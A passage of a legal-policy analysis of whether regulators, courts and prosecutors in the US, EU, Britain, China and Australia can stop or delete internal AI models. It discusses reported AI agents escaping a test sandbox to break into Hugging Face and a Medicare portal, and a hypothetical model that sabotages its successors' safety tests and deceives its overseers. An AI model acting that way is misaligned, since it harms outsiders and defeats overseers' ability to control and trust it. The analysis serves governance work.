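All these deletion powers depend mainly on a fault in the data, which has little to do with how dangerous the model is. If a developer trains a model only on licensed text and data it generated lawfully, these laws provide almost no ground for deleting the model, even if it learns to deceive its overseers. Yet a company might have to delete a harmless model that recommends snacks to children if it collected the children's data without their parents' consent.

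The FTC has moved somewhat beyond this limit. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a law paper on the remedy, traces its spread from cases about unlawfully collected data to other kinds of cases. In Rite Aid, for example, the FTC objected mainly to how the company used its system. Even there, the models Rite Aid had to delete were those built from customers' images, and the injured people were customers in its stores.

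An authority that feared a model for other reasons could try to stop it over a fault in its training data. Nearly every frontier model has learned from web text, so the authority could probably find something to investigate. But an order must fit the breach. The EDPB's list of factors concerns the people whose data the developer used, and the FTC's relief has to be tailored to the violation. A developer could also argue that the same reasoning would apply to its competitors' models, which may be why authorities have been reluctant to order the deletion of any large language model.

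### The two test cases

The hypothetical developer trained its coding model on web text that includes personal data about Europeans, and forty engineers use the model in Dublin. If Dublin is the developer's main office in the EU, Ireland's Data Protection Commission would be the lead regulator. The engineers use the model in the context of that office's activities, so the GDPR applies to their use if the weights contain personal data. The developer would argue that the original training took place in California and had nothing to do with Dublin. That argument would be stronger if the office opened after training had finished.

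The commission would then have to show that the developer had no valid legal basis for using the data. It could point to the scale of the scraping and to any sensitive data in the text. The developer would reply that nobody outside the company can query the model about anyone. The commission might order the developer to filter the data or retrain the model, and could ban use of the model until it had done so. Deletion would be hard to justify as proportionate. The internal audit would barely matter, because weakening a successor's safety tests does not harm the people whose data is in the training set. If the developer retrained the model on clean data and the sabotage returned, the commission would have no further ground to act.

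The FTC would have a weaker case. The developer made no promise to the people whose web pages it copied, and the model has injured no consumers. The FTC could argue that a successor model whose safety tests were sabotaged is likely to injure the developer's future customers, but the agency's present leaders would want firmer evidence. A copyright owner could sue in the United States, where the developer would have a good fair use defence. The Munich rulings would not help the owner much, because the weights are in the United States and nobody in Germany uses the model.

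Data protection and copyright law bear on whether anyone could make OpenAI delete the incident model's encrypted weights, because under these laws storage can itself be a breach. Most laws on dangerous technology deal with use, and OpenAI has stopped using the model. But locking the weights away does not resolve a breach that arises from storing personal data OpenAI had no right to process, or songs the model has memorised.

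That gives an authority or a rightholder a possible but unpromising route to deletion. Either would have to prove what is in the weights of a model that only a few OpenAI staff have used. OpenAI could claim the GDPR's research exception, since it has described the model as a research prototype. Secure storage also reduces the risk to the people concerned, which makes deletion harder to defend as proportionate. If OpenAI trained its commercial product, GPT-5.6 Sol, on much the same data, the argument for deletion would apply equally to that model.

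The break-in makes little difference here. The agents may have taken personal data from Hugging Face, and an authority could order OpenAI to erase it. The order would extend to the model only if OpenAI had used that data to train it. The FTC could argue that careless testing was unfair to people whose accounts the agents misused, but the fitting remedy would be better containment rather than deletion of the model.

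## Court orders and criminal law after an internal model harms outsiders

If a model harms someone outside the company, the victim and public prosecutors can go to court, even if the developer never sold the model. The victim can ask for compensation or an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it. Prosecutors can search premises, seize property and bring charges. A judge can grant some of these orders within days. But computer crime law, which offers the strongest remedies, generally requires that a person meant to gain access, and nobody at OpenAI meant to break into Hugging Face.

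### Whose intention counts

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the main American hacking law, makes it a crime, among other things, to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the actions that OpenAI described would probably fall under this law if a human had carried them out. A model is not a legal person, however, so a prosecutor would have to prove what someone at the company intended. For the company itself to be guilty, an employee must have committed the crime in the course of the job.

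One offence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that it could be reckless to disable a capable model's safeguards, set it to exploit software and leave it a link to the outside world. That may well be reckless, but the prosecutor would still have to prove intentional access, because recklessness in this offence concerns only the damage.

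The precedents they cite have the same weakness, because both involved software meant to run on other people's machines, while OpenAI's staff meant their agents to attack targets inside a sandbox. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, who wrote a self-replicating program to enter other people's computers. It spread through university, government and military computers and caused damage without further direction from him. In 2021 another court let a car owner sue Porsche over a remote software update that the company had deliberately sent to its cars and that had unintentionally damaged the owner's car.

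A prosecutor might have a stronger case based on OpenAI's conduct in the days after 7 July, when it resumed its tests even though agents had already reached the internet. American courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge, so a person who believes something is very likely and deliberately avoids finding out counts as knowing it. But OpenAI had added restrictions before it resumed the tests, and a fear that agents might escape would not show that it intended them to break into anything.

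In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. The order may make an investigation more likely, but it does not change what a prosecutor must prove. As Cohen and colleagues note, no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

### An injunction for the victim

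The CFAA also lets victims sue for compensation and an injunction. A company suing would normally have to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, which Hugging Face could do easily. It would also have to prove a violation of the Act, including intent, though only on the balance of probabilities. It could not avoid proving intent by claiming that the model was negligently designed, because the same provision excludes claims over negligently designed software.

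In an emergency, a federal judge can grant a temporary order within a day or so, without hearing the other side. The order can last up to 14 days. A preliminary injunction, which lasts until trial, usually takes weeks or months to get. For either, the victim must show that it is likely to win and that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order. A permanent injunction can take years. WhatsApp sued the spyware company NSO Group in October 2019 and won one in October 2025.

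Hugging Face would have had an excellent case for an emergency order while the agents were inside its network, but it did not know then whom to sue. OpenAI had stopped the tests by the time it came forward, and past harm alone does not justify an injunction. In 1983 the Supreme Court refused one to a man whom Los Angeles police had choked during a traffic stop, because he could not show that they were likely to choke him again. Hugging Face could reply that OpenAI stopped the tests voluntarily and decides for itself when to restart them, and courts are wary of dismissing a case just because the defendant has promised not to repeat the conduct.

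A judge would normally forbid the harmful conduct, for example by ordering OpenAI to keep its agents off Hugging Face's systems. A judge could also target the software itself. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a federal court in California ordered a company to destroy software designed to access Facebook. But that software had only one purpose, and the incident model has many uses besides hacking. An injunction must also burden the defendant no more than is necessary to protect the plaintiff. A judge might therefore forbid OpenAI to use the model in cybersecurity tests with any route to the internet, but would be unlikely to order its deletion.

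The agents also downloaded Hugging Face's private code. Ritti (2026), in *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct*, reports that this has raised new questions about whether developers are liable under intellectual property law for what autonomous agents do. If the code contained trade secrets, a court could in extraordinary cases order its seizure without warning. The order would target the copied files, and would be hard to extend to the model unless OpenAI had trained the model on those files.

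### Negligence and public nuisance

A negligence claim does not require intent. The victim must show that the developer owed it a duty of care, took too little care and so caused harm that it could have foreseen. OpenAI's own warnings between late May and early July are much better evidence of foreseeability than the paper that introduced ExploitGym in May 2026, whose sixteen authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several universities and institutes. In that paper's tests, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, the hidden markers that prove an attack has worked, but only 120 counted because the model captured the other 90 through weaknesses it was not assigned to attack. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* concludes from the paper that OpenAI itself had said such an incident could happen. That overstates the finding, since an agent that picks a different weakness within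 a test has not left the test.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, also bars a developer from avoiding liability by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The developer can still argue that it took reasonable care or could not have foreseen what happened.

A negligence lawsuit is a poor way to stop a model, because the usual remedy is money, often awarded years later. California courts also generally refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses between companies with no special relationship, so Hugging Face might have to show damage to its property. A judge can order a defendant to end a continuing danger if money would not be enough, but the order would probably restrict the careless testing and not the model itself.

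Public nuisance is more promising. It covers unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, and in California the attorney general and local prosecutors can ask a court to order its cause removed. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on this law. The state does not have to prove that anyone intended a break-in, but it must show substantial harm to a community or a considerable number of people. OpenAI could argue that the intrusion harmed a few companies and not the public. California might point to the many developers who rely on Hugging Face.

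Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld most of a ruling requiring paint makers to pay for removing lead paint from homes. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court rejected a nuisance claim against an opioid manufacturer, partly because the company no longer controlled the drugs after selling them. A developer could not make that argument about an internal model, because the model never leaves its control.

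Abatement targets the source of the harm, so nuisance is the civil claim most likely to produce an order covering the model itself. A court could require OpenAI to keep the weights locked until an independent tester approves a restart, and could do so by preliminary injunction if the state showed an urgent risk. Deletion would be harder to justify, since weights in secure storage do not interfere with anybody.

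### Search, seizure and forfeiture

Prosecutors can act fastest with a search warrant, which a judge can issue within hours. They need probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime, or property used to commit one, at a particular place. Investigators usually copy electronic evidence, and if they copied a model's weights, the developer could keep using the originals. They could remove the machines instead, but a frontier model may run on thousands of chips in several data centres, and there may be copies elsewhere.

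Forfeiture permanently transfers property to the government. It is the only one of these remedies that targets property rather than conduct. The CFAA allows it for personal property used to commit a violation. Model weights arguably qualify, though that reading is untested. Prosecutors can seek forfeiture after a conviction, or bring a separate civil case against the property without convicting anyone. They can also ask a court to freeze property before trial. An emergency freeze without notice can last up to 14 days.

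Even civil forfeiture requires a violation of the Act, so it probably fails unless an employee intended the access. The developer could also invoke the constitutional ban on excessive fines, which bars forfeitures grossly disproportionate to the offence. Forfeiting a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars might well violate the ban if the victim had spent a small fraction of that amount on repairs.

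Prosecutors often settle corporate cases through a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends the charges while the company keeps certain promises. OpenAI could promise to leave the model involved in the incident switched off and let an outside monitor verify that it stays off. But a company with a good argument that it lacked criminal intent has little reason to promise much.

### After the Hugging Face intrusion

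Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew that OpenAI was the source, according to Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker*. Once OpenAI admitted responsibility, the two companies worked together. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation and repairs. Delangue also wanted $100 million from OpenAI, judging by the headline of The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

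A Huxiu commentary noted in early September that Hugging Face had not pursued civil liability. It described this as a rational business decision for a company with its own security team, the means to absorb the damage and a long commercial relationship with OpenAI. It warned that an escaped model might instead hit a hospital or a power grid, where the victims would be members of the public who could not identify the source.

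Some victims never notice that a model has entered their systems. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had done this to three organisations during tests, and Cohen and colleagues report that two of them had not detected it. Without Anthropic's disclosure, those two would not have known whom to sue.

The main legal action over the Hugging Face intrusion has come from the states, above all California. By early December 2026, no prosecutor had publicly announced criminal charges.

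### The Medicare breach

An OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government system three weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. Services Australia, which administers the public health insurance scheme Medicare, runs the system, an online portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent hacked into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

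OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia's inbox for public tip-offs. It wrote that the model had run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model reached patient records.

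Information Age describes the agent as internal and lacking the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the access occurred "during internal training and evaluation". The use was therefore internal, but the model may not have been, because a developer can run a commercial model in an internal test, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could be criminally charged, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). The most obvious charge would be unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data under section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code, which requires the prosecution to prove that the accused intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. In Information Age's *Experts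 say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie called AI agents "a poor fit" for such offences because they have no legal personality and cannot hold intent or knowledge.

Australian law is somewhat more favourable to prosecutors than American law. A person "causes" access if their conduct contributes substantially to it, so the employee who started the AI agent could have caused the access. A court can attribute intention to a company whose culture tolerated the offence. But an employee, officer or agent of the company must still have carried out the physical act, and "agent" here presumably means a legal person, not an AI agent. OpenAI could also argue that data the model reached without a password was not "restricted".

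Civil claims also looked weak. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* suggests that people affected by an AI intrusion might sue for serious invasion of privacy. That claim requires intentional or reckless conduct, and in this case there was no sign that anyone's personal information had been exposed.

In November, ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over it.

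### Australia's proposed offence

The prime minister's department (PM&C) reviewed the incident in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. It found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in both timing and method, and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour, with deadlines. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations.

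Another recommendation was to explore a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it had developed behaved harmfully and the company had not taken "reasonable steps" (quoted in Bot Mutiny) to stop this. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. A company is liable if an associate pays a bribe on its behalf, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent this. In *Humans or robots?*, Taylor (2026) quotes the lawyer Avinash Singh as saying that no current offence covers harm that AI causes without human intent or negligence.

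The new offence would remove the main obstacle to prosecuting a case like the Hugging Face intrusion, because the court would assess the company's precautions rather than its intentions. OpenAI would find it hard to show that resuming the tests on 7 July was reasonable. But a conviction would come after the harm, and punishing a company does not in itself stop it from using the model.

The government also plans a new regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The duties would cover development as well as deployment, so they could apply to an internal model. According to ABC News, they would bind frontier companies that want to operate in Australia, so the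 law's reach would again depend partly on companies wanting access to a market. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the June breach would have violated the legislation.

### The hypothetical coding model

None of this lets anyone stop the hypothetical coding model. It works on its developer's computers with the developer's permission, so a prosecutor cannot charge unauthorised access. A court also cannot issue a search warrant without probable cause to suspect a crime, or order forfeiture without a violation.

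A private plaintiff would fail at the start, because federal courts hear only people who have suffered a concrete injury or face an imminent one, and negligence requires actual damage. The forty engineers in Dublin have not been hurt, and neither have the people who may one day use the successor. The model has deceived only its developer, whose managers have decided to keep using the model.

California's attorney general could ask a court to stop a nuisance before it happens. Courts sometimes agree, but they want strong evidence that the harm is coming. The audit shows that the model weakens its successors' safety tests, but it does not establish that a successor is dangerous, that the developer will release it, or whom it would hurt.

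The proposed Australian offence would not help either, even if it applied to a company in California, because it requires harmful conduct that the company failed to prevent. A court might count sabotaged safety tests as harmful conduct, but the proposal seems meant to cover harm to other people.

If the developer later sold a successor that injured a customer, the customer could sue and might obtain the old audit as evidence. By then the developer would already have used the older model to train the successor. A judge would most likely restrict the product that caused the injury, so the developer could keep using the older model to train its next model.

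## Powers over internal models in Britain and China

Among frontier developers, Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though the American company Alphabet owns it, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are based in China. Neither country has a statute written for frontier models. British ministers can ask to test a model, but outside an emergency they have almost no power to stop its developer from using it. China's rules on generative AI don't cover internal models, but its cybersecurity and data laws do.

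### What Britain's AI Security Institute may do

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful models, but two years later there were none. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It lists ten gaps, including weak controls on training and on internal deployment before release, and no power to restrict or halt deployment. Lord Holmes introduced a private member's bill in 2023 and again in 2025 that would have created an AI regulator, but it did not become law.

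The AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, employs more than 100 technical specialists to test advanced models. It is not a regulator, and it tests what companies agree to show it. No statute lets it demand a model, enter a data centre or give orders to a developer. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

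In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, the minister for AI described weeks of work with developers and the US government to keep the institute's existing access to the most powerful models "before they're released" (Narayan, 2026). The institute was by then evaluating Gemini 4 Argon, among others. A government with a legal right of access would have had less need to negotiate. The arrangement also concerns models due for release, so a developer that planned no release might see no reason to offer its model for testing.

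The government's public advice to developers also covers only release. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan told companies not to release a system if they could not control its risks. A company that used a dangerous model only internally would be following that advice. Narayan also promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

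The closest thing to a stop power before Parliament was in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). The bill would extend Britain's existing rules for essential services, such as energy and health, to data centres and important suppliers. As introduced, it covers a data centre that a company runs only for itself if the site has a capacity of at least 10 megawatts. A frontier developer with its own data centre of that size in Britain could therefore come under the bill even if it sold nothing.

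Part 4 of the bill would let a minister direct regulators or regulated companies to take proportionate action against actual or prospective threats to national security, according to a memorandum published by UK Parliament. This power could be enough to make a developer disconnect an internal model that was attacking other networks, but it is less clear that a minister could order the model switched off. In February the Liberal Democrat MP David Chadwick moved an amendment, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026), to let directions require a company to "remove, disable or modify hardware, software or other facilities". He evidently did not think the clause plainly allowed this already.

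*Labour MP Alex Sobel's amendment* would have allowed regulations giving ministers a more explicit power to order the shutdown of data centres, or of "AI systems used or deployed by a data centre", in an AI security or operational emergency. The wording does not depend on release, so it suits internal models well. But a developer renting space in a data centre could argue that the developer, not the data centre, was using the system. Five months after the Commons debated the bill's amendments, the committee still listed the lack of a power to stop a model among the gaps in British law.

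The government tabled its own AI amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as finding out how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. Smith (2026), in the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it much more widely, as a broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refuse. On Smith's reading, a developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model.

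That route would cover most large developers, because most of them sell models to important customers, but it would not cover a company that supplied nobody. Even if a developer counted as a critical supplier, ministers would have to show that the powers extend to models other than the one it supplies. It would help their case that a fault in an internal coding model could spread to the commercial product.

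The bill passed the Commons in June. On 16 November it was still going through Parliament, with a major vote eight days away (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). Even if the bill passed, the AI powers would not be usable at once, because the government plans a consultation and secondary legislation first.

### National security and emergency law

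The National Security and Investment Act 2021, Britain's best-known national security power over technology, applies only when someone gains control of a company or a sensitive asset. Ministers can review such a deal and block it, undo it or attach conditions. Assets include software, algorithms and trade secrets, so model weights should qualify. In 2022 the government used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

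A developer that trained its own model has not acquired it from anyone, so ministers cannot intervene under the Act. They could intervene later if an investor took more than 25% of the company, or if an American parent gave its London subsidiary the right to use the weights. They could then impose conditions on how the subsidiary used the model, provided these were necessary and proportionate to protect national security. But a company could avoid that review by leaving its ownership and licences unchanged.

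The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers far stronger powers. In an emergency, they can make temporary regulations that ban specified activities and allow property to be confiscated or destroyed, with or without compensation. English courts have been reluctant to treat pure information as property, but the drives that hold a model's weights are clearly property. Ministers could therefore already use the Act to have a model destroyed, or at least the copies of it in Britain.

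The government can make these regulations only in an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or that involves war or terrorism threatening serious damage to security. The need must also be urgent, and existing law must be inadequate. The regulations lapse after 30 days at most, or within seven days if Parliament does not approve them. The government did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic. It could justify using the power against an agent that was shutting down hospitals, but hardly against one that had copied some private datasets.

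Workplace safety law provides a more ordinary power to stop dangerous work. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect both staff and outsiders from risks created by their work, so far as is reasonably practicable. An inspector who believes that an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury can prohibit it immediately. The duty and the power both apply whether or not anything is sold. An inspector could plausibly stop an internal model that was running a chemistry laboratory unsafely, but a model that only writes code poses no such direct risk of injury.

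### The internal-use exclusion in China's 2023 measures

China's main rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. Article 2 applies them to services that offer generated text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Its third paragraph excludes companies, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use generative AI but do not provide such services to the public there.

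This exclusion is much clearer than anything in the EU AI Act. It covers use as well as development, so a Chinese developer can use a model in its daily work without losing the exclusion. A developer that also runs a public chatbot probably keeps the exclusion for its internal models, since the measures regulate services and only the chatbot is a public service.

The measures can still affect an internal model indirectly. Article 7 requires the provider of a public service to use training data and foundation models from lawful sources and to take effective steps to improve the data's quality. If an internal model generated training data for a public successor, regulators could ask about that data. Because services that can influence public opinion need a security assessment, regulators could also delay the successor, but the measures would not let them stop the internal model.

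### Orders under China's cybersecurity and data laws

The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 applies to anyone who builds, runs, maintains or uses a network in China. It counts a network's owner or manager as a "network operator", so a developer has duties under it even without customers. Operators must protect their networks against attacks, keep logs for at least six months and prepare for incidents. Rules in force since November 2025 give most operators four hours to report a serious incident.

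If a Chinese government department at provincial level or above finds a relatively large security risk in a network, it can summon the head of the company that runs the network, and the company must then remove the danger. The department can act on a risk inside the company before it causes harm. British ministers cannot act on such a risk in ordinary times.

A company that neglects its duties faces correction orders and fines. Amendments in force since January 2026 raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, for violations with the gravest consequences. They also added an article on AI, which calls for closer risk monitoring and safety supervision but creates no new power to stop a model.

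The Data Security Law of 2021 comes closer to a stop order. It covers storing, using and processing data, and defines data as any record of information, which on its face includes model weights. A company that discovers a security flaw must fix it immediately. If it breaches its duties to protect data and either refuses to correct the problem or causes a large leak, the authorities can suspend the "relevant business" or revoke its licence. A developer would be taking a considerable risk if it relied on the argument that internal research is not a business.

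These laws protect networks and data, which limits what officials can lawfully order. They cover an agent that breaks into servers, but may not cover a model that deceives its overseers unless it also leaks files or plants weaknesses in code. Neither law expressly lets an authority order a company to delete a model. However, the Data Security Law obliges companies to cooperate when the police or state security bodies need data to protect national security or investigate a crime, so Chinese officials could obtain a developer's internal audit much more easily than their British counterparts could.

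### The plan of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The announcement does not bind companies, but such standards could cover a model before release, or one that its developer never releases, because a life cycle normally includes development and testing.

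Many Chinese standards are voluntary, but the Standardization Law bars companies from producing, selling, importing or providing products or services that fail a mandatory one. Because the ban covers production, a mandatory standard could apply before anything reached the market, although a developer might dispute whether a model it never sells is a product.

One draft, a model AI law that scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published in 2023, would clearly cover internal models because it applies to developing and using AI as well as providing it. It would also require permits for activities on a "negative list", but it is an academic proposal without official status. According to Huxiu's legal commentary, lawmakers in various countries may create a category of "quasi-provider", with duties during training and testing such as monitoring a model's reasoning and isolating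 its network in two layers. The commentary advises Chinese companies to adopt such controls now to gain a competitive advantage.

### Influence without a written power

Chinese officials can often direct companies without a statute. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. That instruction concerned what companies ran in their own data centres, as an instruction about an internal model would. Few developers would refuse such an instruction, because they depend on the same authorities to approve their public services.

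This influence is an unreliable safeguard. Officials must know that a model is dangerous before they can ask a company to stop it, and they have reason to hesitate because China wants its developers to catch up with American ones. When an instruction is private, outsiders cannot check whether the company obeyed, and the company has little chance to challenge it.

Britain has much less influence of this kind. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction. Smith argued that Britain depends on access to those models. He cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Ministers who pressed a foreign developer hard over an internal model might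 worry about losing access to its next product. They have more influence over Google DeepMind, which has many staff and offices to protect in London, but its American parent could move the weights abroad.

### The two test cases

Neither Britain nor China could realistically have made OpenAI lock up or delete the incident model if its weights and users were in the United States. British police could have investigated if the agents had entered computers in Britain, but the Computer Misuse Act 1990, like its American equivalent, requires intent. Narayan told Parliament in October that the government was still developing its plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm.

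Suppose instead that a London company had run the same tests. Before the intrusion, the AI Security Institute could have advised the company to stop but not ordered it to. The cyber bill might one day let a minister order the agents' data centre to cut their internet access if there were a threat to national security. Deletion would require emergency regulations, and the damage at Hugging Face was far from serious enough to allow them.

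If the company had been in Hangzhou, the Chinese authorities would have had a better chance of preventing the intrusion. By early July, the agents had reached the internet without permission and overloaded an internal service, which plainly made them a network security risk. The authorities could have summoned the managers and required them to remove the risk, which in practice might have meant ending the tests. After the intrusion, the authorities could have argued that resuming the tests breached the duty to fix known flaws, and suspended that part of the business if the company resisted. They would still have lacked a clear power to order deletion.

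The hypothetical coding model has no connection with Britain or China, because it belongs to a Californian company with an office in Dublin. If the forty engineers moved to London, the Information Commissioner could examine the training data under rules similar to the GDPR, but no British authority could order the company to stop using the model on the grounds that it sabotages safety tests.

A Chinese developer of the same model would be exempt from the generative AI measures, and the sabotage alone might not count as a risk to networks or data. Regulators could block the public release of a successor until its developer had repeated the tests. They would probably have to ask the developer privately to stop using the older model. Its managers would find that request harder to reject than their own auditors' findings.

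## Proposed powers to stop internal models, and the objections

Since 2024, American legislators have drafted several bills that would give an authority more power over frontier models. The most important difference between them is whether the power applies only once a model is released. If so, a developer can avoid it by keeping the model in-house, however high the fines are.

### California's vetoed bill

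SB 1047 passed the California legislature in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training, the model and any derivatives the developer controlled.

The bill would also have banned a developer from using a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The ban would have applied even to unreleased models. It exempted use exclusively for training or evaluating the model, but not ordinary work inside the company. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. An early version expressly let courts order the deletion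 of a model and its weights, but legislators removed that wording.

The ban would have covered the hypothetical coding model, because the exemption for training or evaluating a model would not have extended to using it to write product code or train a successor. The attorney general would still have had to prove an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the audit alone might not have proved it. OpenAI could have claimed the exemption for the ExploitGym tests, since they were evaluations. But it would have needed a working shutdown capability before training began, and it might have had to explain why its first sweep missed a saved version of the incident model.

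Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied whether or not a model was used in a high-risk setting. SB 53 contains neither the ban nor the shutdown duty.

### Testing without a power to stop

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its model. A developer that refused to take part or deployed anyway would be fined at least $1 million a day.

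To "deploy" a system means to release it, sell it or give access to it "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban on deployment would never apply to internal use. The duty to take part does not depend on deployment and can begin as soon as a developer takes steps to start a training run. A company that kept its model in-house and refused to take part would therefore face a fine of at least $365 million a year.

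The department could use the programme to examine the hypothetical coding model. The bill's definition of "scheming behavior" includes deceiving human operators by trying to subvert oversight, which is close to what the audit found. But the department could only report its results, recommend ways to contain the model and advise Congress on permanent rules. It could not even block a release because of bad results, since the bill only requires the developer to take part in the programme. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law.

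### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models were behind the Hugging Face intrusion. The draft is dated 13 July, before OpenAI's disclosure. That may explain why it fits the incident so poorly.

The bill would require covered companies to keep the technical means to stop their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to stop those models. A "covered technology" is an AI system developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A "covered entity" is a company that operates such a technology, offers it to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill would therefore not cover a developer that sells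 nothing, regardless of what its model does.

The bill's effect on the internal models of a company that also sells AI is less clear. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) treats the bill as covering only systems that companies offer to others. The conditions for a covered entity support that reading, because they all refer to the same technology. But the definition of a covered technology depends only on computing cost, and the shutdown duty applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity". DHS could argue that OpenAI is a covered entity because of its commercial models, and that its large internal models are then covered too. The department would also have to update both definitions every year, so it could try to settle the question by rule.

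DHS could issue an order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario.

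The department could then order any proportionate action, including cutting off users, stopping the model from running and shutting it down. The company would have to preserve the weights, so the bill excludes deletion, at least at first. The company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the request to DHS would not suspend the order. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, which is too much for even a developer with revenue of $20 billion to treat as a routine cost of doing business.

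The bill's definition of loss of control requires the system to pursue an unintended goal. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) instead summarised it as a risky action that the developer did not intend. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used unauthorised means, but they were pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them, which was to solve ExploitGym. The attack might therefore fall outside the bill's definition, although DHS could point to the bill's examples of loss of control, which include altering safety restrictions without permission.

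A bigger problem is that all four kinds of incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI would say the intrusion happened during a test. DHS could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. That seems the better reading, since the exclusion presumably exists so developers can safely provoke bad behaviour. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a court could accept OpenAI's argument.

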